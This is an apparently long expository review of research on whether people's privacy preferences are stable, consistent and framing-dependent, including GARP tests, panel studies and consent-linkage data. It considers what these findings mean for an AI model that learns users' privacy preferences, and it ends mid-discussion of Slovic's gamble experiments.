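People's decisions about disclosure depended on both how much privacy protection they actually had and whether it had increased or decreased. When people predicted what they would do, they overestimated the effect of the actual level of protection and underestimated the effect of the change. If that is right, a system that learns from hypothetical questions will overestimate how consistent people are.

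Giving people different histories of protection changes more than how they frame the current level. Someone who has just had encryption learns that it was available and may wonder why the researchers dropped it. Someone from the low-protection group has already given answers linked to an email address and may feel there is less left to protect, much as people who had signed in with Google asked a lower price for their phone numbers. More basically, the result itself is in doubt. A later replication, which also used the original methods, confirmed that actual protection affects hypothetical choices, but found that neither actual protection nor the direction of change affected real ones. So one result supports the idea that relative risk affects real disclosures, and one goes against it.

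Merely mentioning privacy seems to make people more guarded. Marreiros, Tonin and colleagues (2017), in *Now that you mention it*, asked 508 people to read a news extract and then answer personal questions, most of which had a "prefer not to say" option. One extract described Facebook making money from users' data, another described Dropbox and Microsoft adopting a standard to protect it, and a third described the health benefits of wearable devices. Readers of either privacy extract, even the positive one, gave less of their identifying and sensitive information than readers of the third. People couldn't learn from news about Dropbox how university researchers would treat their survey answers, so the extracts probably worked by reminding them of privacy rather than by giving them new information. The extracts did not change people's stated attitudes to privacy.

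Athey and colleagues found something closer to the opposite. Half of the MIT students read that an encryption program called PGP would keep governments and internet providers from reading their messages. In the study, PGP protected only the message that told the organisers where to send the Bitcoin. Yet these students were 3.8 percentage points less likely to keep their wallet separate from their bank account, a step that would have made government tracking harder. Athey and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. If the students mistakenly thought that encryption also covered their later spending, their preferences may not have changed.

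Researchers explain the two results differently. Marreiros and colleagues say that talk of protection reminds people of a worry they already had, and John and colleagues use the same idea to explain why promises of confidentiality have sometimes made people less willing to answer sensitive questions. Athey and colleagues say that talk of protection makes people feel safe. Both explanations are plausible, but a designer could not use them to predict whether adding a reassuring sentence to a form will make people disclose more or less.

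### Question order, other people's answers and chatbots

Real forms combine several cues at once. *Disclosure decisions* (Themistocleous et al., 2026) tested 27 combinations of cues on 1,276 people in the UK. Participants received 18 questions from a fictional data company, on subjects from shopping to sexual preferences, and could decline to answer any of them.

| What varied | Version | Questions answered |
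|---|---|---|
| Order of questions | Least invasive first | 93.9% |
| | Random | 91.4% |
| | Most invasive first | 89.8% |
| Claim about other people | Over 90% had answered | 94.0% |
| | No claim | 91.8% |
| | Under 45% had answered | 89.4% |
| Statement before each question | Reason for asking | 93.3% |
| | No statement | 92.0% |
| | Irrelevant fact about the company | 90.9% |

The differences are small, partly because most people answered nearly everything. Combining the best versions of all three cues raised the disclosure rate to 96.3%, not significantly higher than the 95.2% for the claim about other people alone. The evidence on reasons is the weakest. The article gives a *p*-value of 0.05 for the 1.3-point gap between a reason and no statement, but 0.997 for the 1.1-point gap between no statement and an irrelevant fact. Because the groups are almost the same size, those figures can't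 both be right.

Only the order of the questions is close to a frame, because everyone eventually saw the same 18. Even then, people who saw an invasive question first learned early what kind of survey it was. People could infer from the invented percentages what was normal, and perhaps that one more answer would hardly stand out. The reasons described how the company would use the data. A person with perfectly stable preferences could disclose more or less in response to both the percentages and the reasons.

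The question-order result conflicts with a 2012 experiment led by Acquisti, in which people disclosed more when the most intrusive questions came first. This is possibly because Themistocleous and colleagues counted any answer as disclosure, including a false denial. Starting with less intrusive questions may keep people answering without making them more honest. Until someone tests both orders with both measures, it isn't safe for a user model to assume that either order increases disclosure.

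The same article connects these cues to conversations with machines. In a 2000 experiment by Youngme Moon, people revealed more to a computer that displayed facts about itself, such as its processor speed, before asking personal questions than to one that only asked. Adam and Benlian reported in 2024 that users were more likely to give a chatbot their email address if it had first offered them useful addresses. Those users received a benefit, which can explain the result without a framing effect. A benefit can't explain Moon's result, since nobody gains from knowing a processor's speed, but the irrelevant company facts in the 2026 experiment did not increase disclosure. That experiment used a web form rather than a conversation, so it remains unclear whether a chatbot's small talk would increase disclosure.

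## Do people's privacy preferences last over time?

The framing experiments mostly compared different groups of people who answered at about the same time. An assistant also depends on each person's preferences lasting, because it learns from what someone decided in March and has to act for them in June.

Calling preferences "stable over time" can mean that the group average stays the same, that people keep their rank relative to one another, or that each person gives the same answer again. Suppose five people each receive ten requests for information in March and the same ten in June. The table shows how many requests each person agrees to in March and in two possible versions of June.

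| Person | March | June, average unchanged | June, ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Ben | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Chloe | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Dev | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Ema | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 4 |

In the first version of June, the average is still five, so a survey would find no change in attitudes. But all five people have changed their answers, and their March totals don't help predict who agrees to the most requests in June. In the second version, everyone agrees to one fewer request, so the average falls. But anyone who knew about the overall shift could use the March totals to predict each person's June total exactly.

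The number of requests a person agrees to can stay the same even if their answers change. If Chloe had agreed to five requests both times, they might have come from shops in March and from employers in June. An assistant has to predict answers to particular requests, so a steady total isn't enough.

### The same people, six months apart

Most research on the privacy paradox compares different people to see whether those who worry more also share less. A panel study in Germany instead surveyed the same people three times, every six months from May 2014 to May 2015. The researchers analysed answers from 1,403 internet users, whose average age was 54. Participants rated how concerned they were about online privacy, how often they gave out ten kinds of information online (such as a phone number or financial details), and how sensible they thought it was to give out each kind.

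On five-point scales, average concern went from 3.67 to 3.62 to 3.59, and average sharing from 2.12 to 2.13 to 2.10. The group average was therefore almost constant. To study individuals, the researchers used a model that splits each score into parts:

$$x_{it} = \mu_t + B_i + W_{it}$$

Here *x* is person *i*'s score in survey *t*, and *μ* is the group average in that survey. *B* is the person's lasting difference from the average, and *W* is a temporary departure from their usual level. Someone whose worry is usually 1 point above average, but is 1.3 points above average this month, has a *B* of 1 and a *W* of 0.3.

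Lasting differences between people accounted for 74% of the variation in concern, 64% in sharing and 59% in attitudes. If the temporary variation in one survey is independent of that in the next, these percentages are also the expected correlations between the two surveys. For sharing, the correlation would be 0.64, meaning that people who shared a lot in one survey would mostly do so in the next, with plenty of exceptions.

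| Measures compared | Lasting differences between people | Temporary changes in the first survey | Effect of a change in the first measure on the second, six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern and sharing | −0.09 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Attitude and sharing | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Concern and attitude | −0.31 | −0.06 | −0.02 |

None of the six-month effects was statistically significant, and neither was the −0.06. A person's attitude predicts well whether they share more than other people, but it poorly predicts when they will share more than they usually do. Someone who is more worried than usual today is no more likely to share less in six months. This would make sense if people vary around a personal level that changes slowly, although the researchers point out that effects might appear over shorter intervals.

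The rank stability is encouraging for a user model, but part of it may have little to do with privacy. Participants reported how often they gave out information, which depends on how much they shop and bank online. Someone who keeps ordering parcels will report sharing their address often in each six-monthly survey, even if they have no settled view about sharing it. The sample also shrank from 3,278 people in the first survey to 2,021 in the third, and those who stayed may be more consistent than those who left.

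### Trends over several years

Average privacy preferences do change over longer periods. In *Shifts in Privacy Concerns*, Goldfarb and Tucker (2012) analysed more than three million responses to an online marketing survey from 2001 to 2008. The income question stayed the same throughout, and people could decline to answer it. About 13% declined, and the rate rose by 1.3 percentage points a year.

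This trend comes from surveying different people at different times. The survey appeared in a pop-up window as people left a website, and the longer working paper, *Technology, Age, and Shifting Privacy Concerns* (2011), explains that each respondent appears in the data only once. The data therefore can't show whether anyone changed their mind, or why refusals were 4.6 points more common at 45 than at 25. People may become more guarded as they age, or earlier generations may always have been more guarded.

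Goldfarb and Tucker attribute 24% of the rise in refusals to people seeing more situations as private. Before the income question, people answered questions about a product. At the start of the period, they were 2.4 points less likely to refuse if the product was something like detergent or a film than if it concerned health or money. This gap narrowed by 0.32 points a year and had almost closed by 2008. Refusals rose by 1.00 point a year in surveys on health or money and by 1.32 points in the others, and dividing the 0.32-point difference by 1.32 gives the 24%.

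The product does not change who receives the income figure, so its influence is close to a framing effect. The frames that matter to people can change, and a model trained on the 2001 answers would have learned an effect that had mostly disappeared seven years later.

It is harder to say whether people's taste for privacy changed. Goldfarb and Tucker argue that people had no explicit gain or risk from answering, so refusals should reflect their underlying preferences. But companies were getting better at combining and selling data, so someone whose taste was the same in 2008 as in 2001 could reasonably have expected more harm from answering. Growing familiarity with the internet doesn't seem to be the cause, since the heaviest users were the most willing to give their income. Three-quarters of the rise in refusals remains unexplained, and some of it may come from changes in who was online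 or who answered surveys.

Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti (2012) followed the same individuals over time in *Silent Listeners*, recording each year from 2005 to 2011 what 5,076 Facebook profiles in the Carnegie Mellon University network showed to strangers in that network. Most belonged to people who were undergraduates at the start. This is the study behind the change in the high-school default.

| Shown to strangers in the network | 2005 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
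|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 86% | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Political affiliation | 60% | 14% | 8% | 6% |
| Phone number | 34% | 4% | 5% | 3% |
| High school | 86% | 22% | 39% | 41% |
| Hometown | 79% | 14% | 33% | 41% |
| Favourite music | 67% | 14% | 37% | 36% |

Stutzman and colleagues report only percentages for the whole group, but they followed the same profiles every year, so the percentages show the minimum number of people who changed. At least 64% of these people must have stopped showing their high school between 2005 and 2009. An assistant that had learned from their 2005 profiles would have been badly out of date by 2009.

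The new defaults affected more than high schools. In late 2009 Facebook introduced a confusing new privacy interface, and in 2010 it began turning entries such as hometown and favourite music into links to pages that were public by default. Public disclosure rebounded in the fields Facebook had converted but kept falling for birth date and political affiliation. The earlier decline has more possible causes, since Facebook opened to people outside universities and gave users finer controls, and many of the students presumably graduated and began looking for jobs. Between March 2008 and October 2009, disclosure fell by roughly 60 to 70% in eleven of the twelve fields, which suggests that many people closed their whole profile at once rather than reconsidering each item.

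The same people were probably sharing more with their friends. Stutzman and colleagues infer this from several sources, including Facebook's 2011 statement that the amount the average user shared was doubling every year. A single score for how private someone is would have missed this, since it can't go up for strangers and down for friends at the same time.

### Experience, and what people shared long ago

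Some changes in privacy preferences may come from people's experiences. For *Taste for Privacy* (2026), Lovato, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues surveyed 782 University of Vermont students in 2023 and 2024. The students rated how comfortable they were sharing identifying information with 17 recipients, from 1 (very comfortable) to 7 (very uncomfortable).

Students of colour were 0.65 points less comfortable sharing information with the police than white students, and non-binary students were less comfortable with the police than men or women. Students in therapy were 0.48 points more comfortable sharing with medical professionals than other students. Students who had experienced more kinds of childhood adversity, such as abuse or neglect, were less comfortable sharing with relatives, the police, doctors, employers and others with power over them. Adversity made no clear difference to their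 comfort with friends or strangers.

Lovato and colleagues conclude that privacy preferences are not fixed individual traits. Their results show that one comfort level per person isn't enough, but a fixed utility function can assign different comfort levels to different recipients. The results on experience compare different people, so they don't show that anyone's preferences changed. Therapy may make people trust doctors, or people who already trust doctors may be more likely to start therapy. The childhood results are less open to this objection because the adversity came before the survey and the students didn't choose it, though other features of their upbringing might explain the pattern.

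The study also found that 62% of students kept their social media profiles private and another 22% used mixed settings. In a 2007 study at a different university, 33% had private Facebook profiles. The two figures come from different students using different sites, so the increase is not evidence that any student became more private. The 782 students in the later study gave 2,912 responses over seven surveys. Their repeated answers could have shown how consistent each student was, but the researchers averaged them to reduce noise.

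Some people say their privacy preferences have changed over time. Xu and Li (2026), in *From Fragmentation to Integration*, interviewed 12 American adults who had concerns about their data. One had joined social media at 13 and posted freely, but later hid many of the old posts. The same person was wary of ChatGPT at first, then shared so much with it that they no longer had "any hesitation". These are memories from a small group chosen for their concerns, so they can't show how common such changes are.

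The interviewees found it hard to apply their new preferences to things they had already shared. One discovered that an app still held past addresses she had forgotten living at. Xu and Li then showed 116 people sketches of nine possible AI tools for managing privacy. The three most popular all dealt with information people had already shared, and one would update old disclosures whenever the user's preferences changed. Mirza and Pöpper likewise found that many Facebook users considered their old posts irrelevant or even embarrassing, but made little use of the site's controls for limiting who could see them. An old post may still be public only because its owner neglected to restrict it, so it gives a system weak evidence of what the owner wants now.

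Researchers disagree about how much people's preferences for who sees their posts change as the posts age. In *The Post Anachronism* (2013), Bauer, Cranor and colleagues surveyed 63 people about who should be able to see some of their Facebook posts, first in the week they wrote them, then a week later and a month later. They asked another 234 people about posts from the past week and from a year earlier. They found that the audience people wanted stayed relatively constant. But in *Retrospective Privacy*, a survey of 193 Facebook users about posts up to two years old, people were significantly less willing to share older posts. *Not Even Past* (2017) found the same in an experiment with 272 people, and the drop was larger for those whose lives had changed in important ways.

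Some of the disagreement may come from the questions asked, since people can be content to leave an old post where it is without wanting to share it now. A lower willingness to share also doesn't necessarily mean that people's tastes have changed. In the 2017 experiment, older posts were less relevant to participants' friends and less representative of the participants themselves, so sharing an old post had different consequences than sharing it when it was new. Only the 63 people in the first study judged the same posts repeatedly, and they did so for just a month.

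### The same question, asked twice

The most useful measure for an assistant's designer would be *test-retest agreement*, the share of identical questions a person answers the same way on two occasions, because it limits how accurately any model can predict that person. Few studies measure it for privacy, and very few seem to ask the same people to put a price on the same data twice. Svirsky, for example, repeated an experiment over several rounds, but with new participants.

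The best direct evidence comes from long-running surveys that ask people for permission to link their answers to official records. Jäckle, Beninger and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding data linkage consent in longitudinal surveys*, analysed requests to link health, tax, education and other records in Understanding Society, a survey of British households. Nearly half of the people who refused a request agreed when asked again in a later year.

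Across all subjects and years, 48% of people agreed every time, 15% never did, and the rest agreed sometimes. These figures combine changes over time with differences between kinds of record, and someone who shares school records but not tax records isn't being inconsistent. Also, it was mostly people who had refused who were asked again, so the survey could detect a change from no to yes much more often than a change from yes to no. Some of the changes may reflect a switch from interviews to web forms, since people were up to 30 percentage points less likely to consent online.

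A British study of children born around the millennium avoids some of these problems. It asked for access to the same kind of record, the child's health records, in three waves. Jäckle and colleagues cite an analysis by Mostafa and Wiggins in which 76% of respondents agreed all three times, 0.5% never agreed and about 24% gave mixed answers. Suppose everyone had the same 91.3% chance of agreeing each time, regardless of their earlier answers. Then 76% (0.913³) would agree every time, about 24% would give mixed answers and fewer than 0.1% would never agree.

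Apart from a small group of firm refusers, this is very close to what happened. Most refusals in that study look like occasional departures from a general willingness to agree, so an assistant that treated one refusal as a settled preference would often be wrong. Other requests produce more lasting refusals. When a large American household survey first asked older members for access to their Medicare records in 2005, 60% agreed and supplied a valid number. Repeated requests over the next ten years added only another 16%, so about 40% of those who had not agreed at first eventually did.

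Repeated asking can also create a misleading record. If half of the remaining refusers agree at each new request, and nobody asks again once a person agrees, only one in eight of the original refusers will still be recorded as refusing after three more requests. People would then appear to have become much more open, although each person's chance of agreeing might never have changed.

Jäckle and colleagues also interviewed 25 members of a related panel. Most could not remember whether they had consented before, and some were surprised by their earlier answers. Many misunderstood what would happen to their data. Some of the changes in consent over the years may therefore come from people understanding the same request differently each time. Better explanations might reduce these changes.

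Agreement is weaker still when the first answer is hypothetical. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (2025) used a 2022 survey that asked people whether they would donate their social media data in various imagined situations. Nine months later, researchers invited the same people to donate it for a real study. The correlation between stated willingness and actual donation was 0.28, so stated willingness accounted for about 8% of the variation in who donated. Because the second request was real as well as later, we can't tell how much of the mismatch came from unstable preferences.

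A better test would repeat the identical request to everyone, including those who agreed the first time. Walzenbach, Jäckle and colleagues (2021) describe one such design in *Consent to Data Linkage*. In May 2018, they asked an online panel about linking tax records, and a year later they repeated some of the questions to measure consistency, but the results they present are about the effects of wording.

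## Are privacy choices consistent enough to fit one utility function?

Researchers can test whether a person's privacy choices are consistent with each other by offering them many different trade-offs in a single session and looking for contradictions. Asking the same question twice shows only whether the person repeats their answer.

### How choices can contradict each other

Suppose a phone gives its owner, Nadia, 12 credits a day to spend on hiding her location and her browsing history. The prices change from day to day, and on two days she makes these choices:

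| | Price of hiding location for an hour | Price of hiding browsing for an hour | Nadia's choice | Cost of her choice | Cost of the other day's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 credit | 2 credits | 2 hours of location, 5 of browsing | 12 | 9 |
| Tuesday | 2 credits | 1 credit | 5 hours of location, 2 of browsing | 12 | 9 |

On Monday, Nadia could have bought Tuesday's combination for 9 credits and spent the other 3 on hiding her location for three more hours. If she values every hidden hour, she must prefer Monday's combination to Tuesday's. But on Tuesday she could have bought Monday's combination with 3 credits to spare, so by the same reasoning she prefers Tuesday's, and no ranking can contain both preferences. Her choices would not conflict if she had bought more of whatever was cheaper each day, such as 8 hours of location and 2 of browsing on Monday and the reverse on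 Tuesday, because she could not have afforded either combination on the other day.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this reasoning to any number of choices. Let *x*ᵗ be the combination that a person chose on occasion *t*, and *p*ᵗ the prices they faced. Their choice reveals that they prefer *x*ᵗ to *x*ˢ, or like it at least as much, if *x*ˢ cost no more than *x*ᵗ on occasion *t*. A chain of such comparisons also counts. Whenever *x*ᵗ is revealed preferred to *x*ˢ in this sense, GARP requires that

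$$p^s \cdot x^t \;\ge\; p^s \cdot x^s$$

The preferred combination must not have been cheaper when the person chose the other one. Nadia's choices break this rule because Monday's combination would have cost 9 credits on Tuesday, when she spent 12.

Choices that pass GARP always fit some utility function, as Afriat's theorem guarantees. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, which proposes using such theorems to evaluate AI systems, gives an equivalent condition that a computer can check. Each choice must have a utility level *u* and a positive number *λ*, the value of one more credit on that occasion, such that for every pair of choices

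$$u_s - u_t \;\le\; \lambda_t \, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t)$$

For Nadia, the two conditions are *u*(Tuesday) − *u*(Monday) ≤ −3*λ*(Monday) and *u*(Monday) − *u*(Tuesday) ≤ −3*λ*(Tuesday). Adding them gives 0 on the left and a negative number on the right, so no utilities can satisfy both. When numbers that meet the conditions exist, we can use them to build a utility function that fits every choice, though many other functions will usually fit too.

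Since one slip is enough to fail GARP, researchers also measure how badly a person fails. The most common measure is the *critical cost efficiency index*. To calculate it, researchers shrink every budget by the same proportion when comparing options, until the contradictions disappear. If Nadia's budgets shrink to just under 9 credits, her choices no longer conflict because she can't afford the other day's combination on either day. Her index is the fraction of the budget that remains, 9/12 or 0.75. Someone who passes GARP scores 1, and many researchers treat 0.95 or more as close enough.

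The index can miss a contradiction. If Tuesday's combination had cost exactly 12 credits on Monday, Nadia would still have contradicted herself, but she would have scored 1 because the slightest cut to her budget would have removed the conflict. Andrews shows that drawing the prices at random avoids this problem, since exact ties then almost never happen.

### Choosing who sees two reports

*Revealed Privacy Preferences* (Lee and Weber, 2025) applied the test to real personal information. Each participant had two reports, one with their intelligence score and one on their body composition. The researchers might show these reports to up to 100 people at two Zurich universities, with the participant's name, signature and photo.

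The *Online Appendix for Revealed Privacy Preferences* (Lee and Weber, 2023) reproduces the instructions. In each of 16 decisions, participants used a slider to trade viewers of the body report against viewers of the intelligence report. One slider ran from 0 body-report viewers and 50 intelligence-report viewers to 100 and 0, so removing two viewers from the body report added one to the intelligence report. A participant might choose 36 viewers for the body report and 32 for the intelligence report. The exchange rate varied between decisions, like the prices on Nadia's phone.

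Participants also made four simpler decisions, including some in which they could freely set the audience for each report. Most wanted as few viewers as possible for both reports, and Lee and Weber call these participants private types. A small group of public types wanted as many viewers as possible for both, and the rest wanted an audience for one report but not the other. Because private types prefer fewer viewers, the researchers reversed the direction of the test for them.

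Of all participants, 63% passed GARP. Random choices would fail at least 96% of the time, even on just eight of the decisions. Private types passed at similar rates on the first eight decisions (86%) and the last eight (88%), so the result doesn't seem to depend on practice.

Lee and Weber describe 63% as comparable to results for other kinds of choice. To compare directly, they gave 94 people the same sliders but replaced viewers with possible losses of money from two accounts, one of which would determine the person's pay. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides two more comparisons. Its participants were customers of a Chinese supermarket chain who divided money between two risky accounts, and the researchers could also see their grocery purchases.

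| What people chose between | Number of choices | Passed GARP |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers of two personal reports | 16 | 63% |
| Possible losses from two accounts | 16 | 44% |
| Money in two risky accounts | 22 | 28% |
| Meat and vegetables, by month | 24 | 16% |

Only the first two rows are closely comparable, because the lower rows involved more choices and therefore more chances to fail. Even between those two, the difference is smaller than it looks. Among the people who wanted to lose as little money as possible, the pass rate rises from 45% to 78% if minor violations are forgiven, and their average index was not statistically different from the one for privacy. Privacy choices in this format were at least no more contradictory than choices about money.

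Some participants may have passed by following a simple rule. Someone who always hides the body report, regardless of how that affects the audience for the other report, never makes inconsistent choices. That rule might express a real preference, or it might just make the task easier. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which people whose choices fitted a utility function were often using rules that merely mimicked one. A system can predict both kinds of people as long as the rule applies, but it has no basis for predicting what someone who used the rule only to simplify the task would do if a third report were added.

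The test may have wrongly failed other participants because it assumes that each person always wants more viewers or always wants fewer. Someone whose ideal is 20 viewers could have a consistent ranking and still fail. When Lee and Weber counted only people whose free choices came within 10% of an extreme, 100 participants fitted none of the types.

The 63% is weak evidence of other kinds of stability. Participants made all 16 choices in one session on the same kind of slider, so the slider, or their mood that day, could have influenced every choice without creating a contradiction. Framing can even reverse a choice without anyone failing GARP. In the gift-card experiment, the starting card strongly affected which card shoppers chose, but each shopper chose only once, and a GARP violation requires at least two choices. Choices based on mistaken beliefs can also satisfy GARP. A participant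 who hadn't realised that the reports would carry their photo could still distribute viewers with perfect consistency.

Andrews similarly argues that an AI system can satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and goals. In a 2023 experiment he cites, the language model GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on the efficiency index when dividing budgets, higher than people in comparable tests. An assistant might therefore be more consistent than the person it acts for, but its consistency would be no evidence that it had learned that person's preferences.

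### Do the choices match what people do elsewhere?

Lee and Weber also asked participants about their everyday sharing. Participants earned a bonus for answers that the researchers could verify, such as which social media accounts they could log in to. Each had a one in ten chance of being checked and would lose the whole bonus for a false answer.

The answers fell into two groups. The first covered how much of a person's Facebook profile was public and how many social networks they posted on publicly. Public types scored 0.73 standard deviations above the average on this measure, and private types scored 0.18 below it. The second group covered data that people exchange for money or services, through store loyalty cards and apps that use their location. The two types did not differ significantly on this second measure.

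Only about 20 public types were in this comparison, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But the pattern makes sense, because the sliders measured how participants felt about other people seeing facts about them, as happens with a public profile, while a loyalty card mostly reveals purchases to a company. A system that learned from the sliders would have had some success with social media settings and little with loyalty cards, even for participants who passed GARP.

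### Putting a price on the same combinations

In the next stage of the experiment, participants priced 40 combinations of viewers, 20 they had chosen themselves and 20 the computer had picked. For each, they stated the lowest payment, from 0 to 40 Swiss francs, for which they would let the researchers show their reports to that many people. They could also refuse every payment in that range. The computer then selected one combination and drew a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as the participant's price, the participant received that amount and the researchers showed the reports. Otherwise, the participant shredded them.

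People do best under this procedure by stating their true minimum, because the price they ask determines only whether they sell, not how much they receive. If someone's true minimum is 10 francs but they ask for 30, they miss out on an offer of 20 that they would have been happy to take.

These prices should agree with the earlier choices. Suppose a participant used a slider to choose 36 viewers of the body report and 32 of the intelligence report, when they could have chosen 100 and none. If they later ask for 25 francs to accept the first combination and 15 to accept the second, they have reversed their preference. Offered 20 francs for either, they would accept the combination they liked less and refuse the one they liked more.

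Only a third of participants were consistent in both stages, so about half of those who passed GARP must have contradicted themselves when they named prices. This is a strict standard, since one small error among 40 prices can be enough to fail, and the chance variation in a logit choice model would produce some errors even with a fixed utility function. But people who had failed GARP made much more costly errors than those who had passed. *Revealed Privacy Preferences* (Weber and Lee, 2019), an earlier summary of the work, reports a difference of 260%, meaning that those who had failed wasted about 3.6 times as much money.

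Private types asked for higher prices than public types, whether or not they had passed GARP, so the prices were not just noise. Participants' satisfaction with their intelligence or body-composition results made no clear difference to the size of their errors, so disappointment with a score doesn't seem to explain the errors. A system could learn from these prices roughly how private someone was, but they would be a less reliable guide to which of two similar combinations that person preferred.

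### Cash or Netflix

Many companies give people services, such as search results, in exchange for their data, so an assistant that handles privacy decisions may have to compare data with both money and goods. The marketing researchers Geoff Tomaino, Klaus Wertenbroch and Daniel Walters ran eleven experiments on this comparison, which they summarize in INSEAD Knowledge's *Putting a Price on Private Data*. Participants said how much cash they would need in exchange for some of their data, such as three hours of location records, and how many units of a good, such as months of Netflix or litres of petrol, they would need for the same data. They also said how much cash they would want in place of that quantity of the good.

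According to *The Price of Privacy May Depend on the Method of Payment* (2021), a recap by the marketing research institute MSI, participants chose the good themselves from a list of eight. They therefore probably didn't undervalue the goods because they had no use for them.

People asked for more when they priced their data directly in cash, so their first and third answers differed. The two would have been the same if people had one value for their data. The difference held across ten kinds of data, including browsing history, a list of the apps on a phone and a saliva sample.

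An example with invented amounts shows why this is a contradiction. Suppose Omar wants at least $60 for three hours of his location data. He would also accept five months of Netflix, which he values at $40, or $8 a month. Now suppose he can keep his data or trade it for either $50 or six months of Netflix. He would rather keep his data than take $50, because he wants at least $60. He would rather take $50 than six months of Netflix, which he values at $48. But he would rather take the six months than keep his data, because five would have been enough.

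$$\text{keep the data} \;\succ\; \$50 \;\succ\; \text{six months of Netflix} \;\succ\; \text{keep the data}$$

These preferences are intransitive, so no utility function can represent them. The gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay can't explain the cycle, because Omar sells his data in both cases and never pays for privacy. His choices violate *procedure invariance*, the requirement that a person's ranking stay the same no matter how someone elicits it.

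Tomaino and colleagues explain the cycle with a principle from cognitive psychology called compatibility: people give more weight to a feature of a choice when it closely matches the scale they answer on. The researchers argue that money is a better match for valuing data than goods are, so a person naming a cash price thinks more about the data they would lose and asks for more. In Omar's case, losing his data counts for $60 when he answers in dollars, but only the equivalent of $40 when he answers in months of Netflix.

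Two of the experiments suggest that uncertainty is also necessary. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, valued their labour equally in cash and goods, but not their data. They know the going rate for their labour, while few people know what three hours of location records are worth. In the other experiment, the researchers told some participants that the market price for such records was $51.50, and the difference between their two valuations disappeared.

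The second result could also be explained by participants basing both answers on the price they had just read, without deciding what their own privacy was worth. A published price would make people's answers more consistent, but a system trained on those answers might mostly learn that price.

The researchers conclude that companies may be underpaying people, because they pay in services, and people ask for less in services than in cash. That is possible, but the experiments don't show that the cash figure is the right one. People might equally be asking for too much in cash.

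These results are compatible with the finding that 63% passed GARP. When people choose with viewer sliders, they answer every question on the same scale. If the scale makes them give privacy more or less weight, it does so each time, so their choices can still fit one utility function. Someone might have one utility function for sliders, another for cash and a third for goods, and pass GARP within each format. The contradictions appear only when researchers combine answers from different formats, as Lee and Weber did when they compared choices with prices.

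A system that learns from yes-or-no permission requests may therefore predict further requests well but misjudge how large a discount would make up for a disclosure. Tan and colleagues' pricing survey found a steady ranking of items, but this doesn't remove the problem, because the ranking was an average across people and all the prices were in money. The reversals in Lee and Weber's experiment show that an individual's ranking can change between formats.

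### Is consistency a trait of the person?

If some people were consistent in everything, a designer could identify them with a short test and trust a fixed utility function for them alone. Chen and colleagues tested whether consistency carries over from one setting to another by comparing how 1,055 shoppers divided money between two risky accounts in an experiment with how the same people had bought meat and vegetables over 24 months. Average consistency, measured by an efficiency index, was about 0.94 in the experiment and 0.95 in the supermarket. But the two scores were uncorrelated, so a person's consistency in the experiment did not help predict their consistency when buying food.

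The supermarket data are a rougher test because shoppers don't see a budget line for meat and vegetables, so the researchers had to construct one from monthly purchases and prices. Shoppers' tastes also shifted towards vegetables in spring, and combining their spring choices with those from autumn or winter produced slightly more contradictions than chance would. Similarly, a person who follows one consistent privacy ranking before a data breach and a stricter one afterwards may fail GARP if a system treats the whole record as a single set of choices.

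With another 302 people, the researchers compared consistency across three experimental tasks, which involved risk, sharing money with a stranger and buying food, but not privacy. Here, people who were more consistent in one task tended to be somewhat more consistent in the others, with correlations of 0.41 between risk and sharing, 0.31 between risk and food, and 0.25 between sharing and food. The tasks had similar screens, so some of the correlation may come from people using the same shortcuts in each, such as choosing an option near the middle.

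Consistency scores are themselves unreliable. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, had 148 people divide imaginary money between themselves and their best friend in three versions of the same task, using a diagram, a slider or a list of options. The coefficient for agreement between a person's scores is 1 if the scores reflect only real differences between people and 0 if they reflect none. It was about 0.4 between the three versions, and 0.51 when 97 of the same people repeated the diagram version five months later. People's relative consistency therefore changed at least as much between versions of the task as it did over five months.

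Unreliable scores make correlations look weaker than they are. If two tasks each have a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect correlation between the underlying traits would be measured as only about 0.5. The correlations of 0.25 to 0.41 between the experimental tasks could therefore come from a fairly strong shared trait. The near-zero correlation between the risk task and supermarket shopping is harder to explain by low reliability.

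Nitsch and colleagues also looked for the cause of the low reliability. Letting people revise their choices did not improve it, which suggests that careless mistakes weren't the main cause. It seems more likely that people's scores differed too little, since most were high. A person's own score predicted their next one about half as accurately as the group average did. On this evidence, a designer would do better to allow for the same modest inconsistency in every user than to sort users into consistent and inconsistent ones with a single test.

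## Why do privacy choices shift?

Suppose a diner gives her phone number on one restaurant's website in March and refuses to give it on another's in June. She may have had no settled view and formed one each time from what was on the screen. She may have disliked sharing her number all along but avoided thinking about it in March. She may have changed her mind after reading about a data breach in May. Or the second restaurant may have wanted the number for advertising, which she doesn't consider a valid reason to have it. Researchers have developed each of these possibilities into a general explanation of why privacy choices shift.

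| Explanation | What stays fixed | What should change a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | No ranking of the options, only the ways in which people form one | Any cue in the question, above all when the stakes are unfamiliar |
| Masking | A taste for privacy | Biases such as temptation, and chances to avoid seeing the cost |
| Beliefs | A taste for privacy | News about how likely or how bad a harm is |
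| Norms | Rules about who should know what in each setting | The recipient, the purpose and the conditions |

### Construction: people form the preference as they choose

In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic thinks that people often form a preference while choosing, instead of looking it up in a stored ranking. He compares these *constructed preferences* to the third umpire's pitches in a borrowed story about baseball. The first umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they aren't anything until he calls them.

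Slovic's main evidence comes from gambles. On the floor of a Las Vegas casino, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs such as this one, in which each chip was worth 25 cents:

- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5

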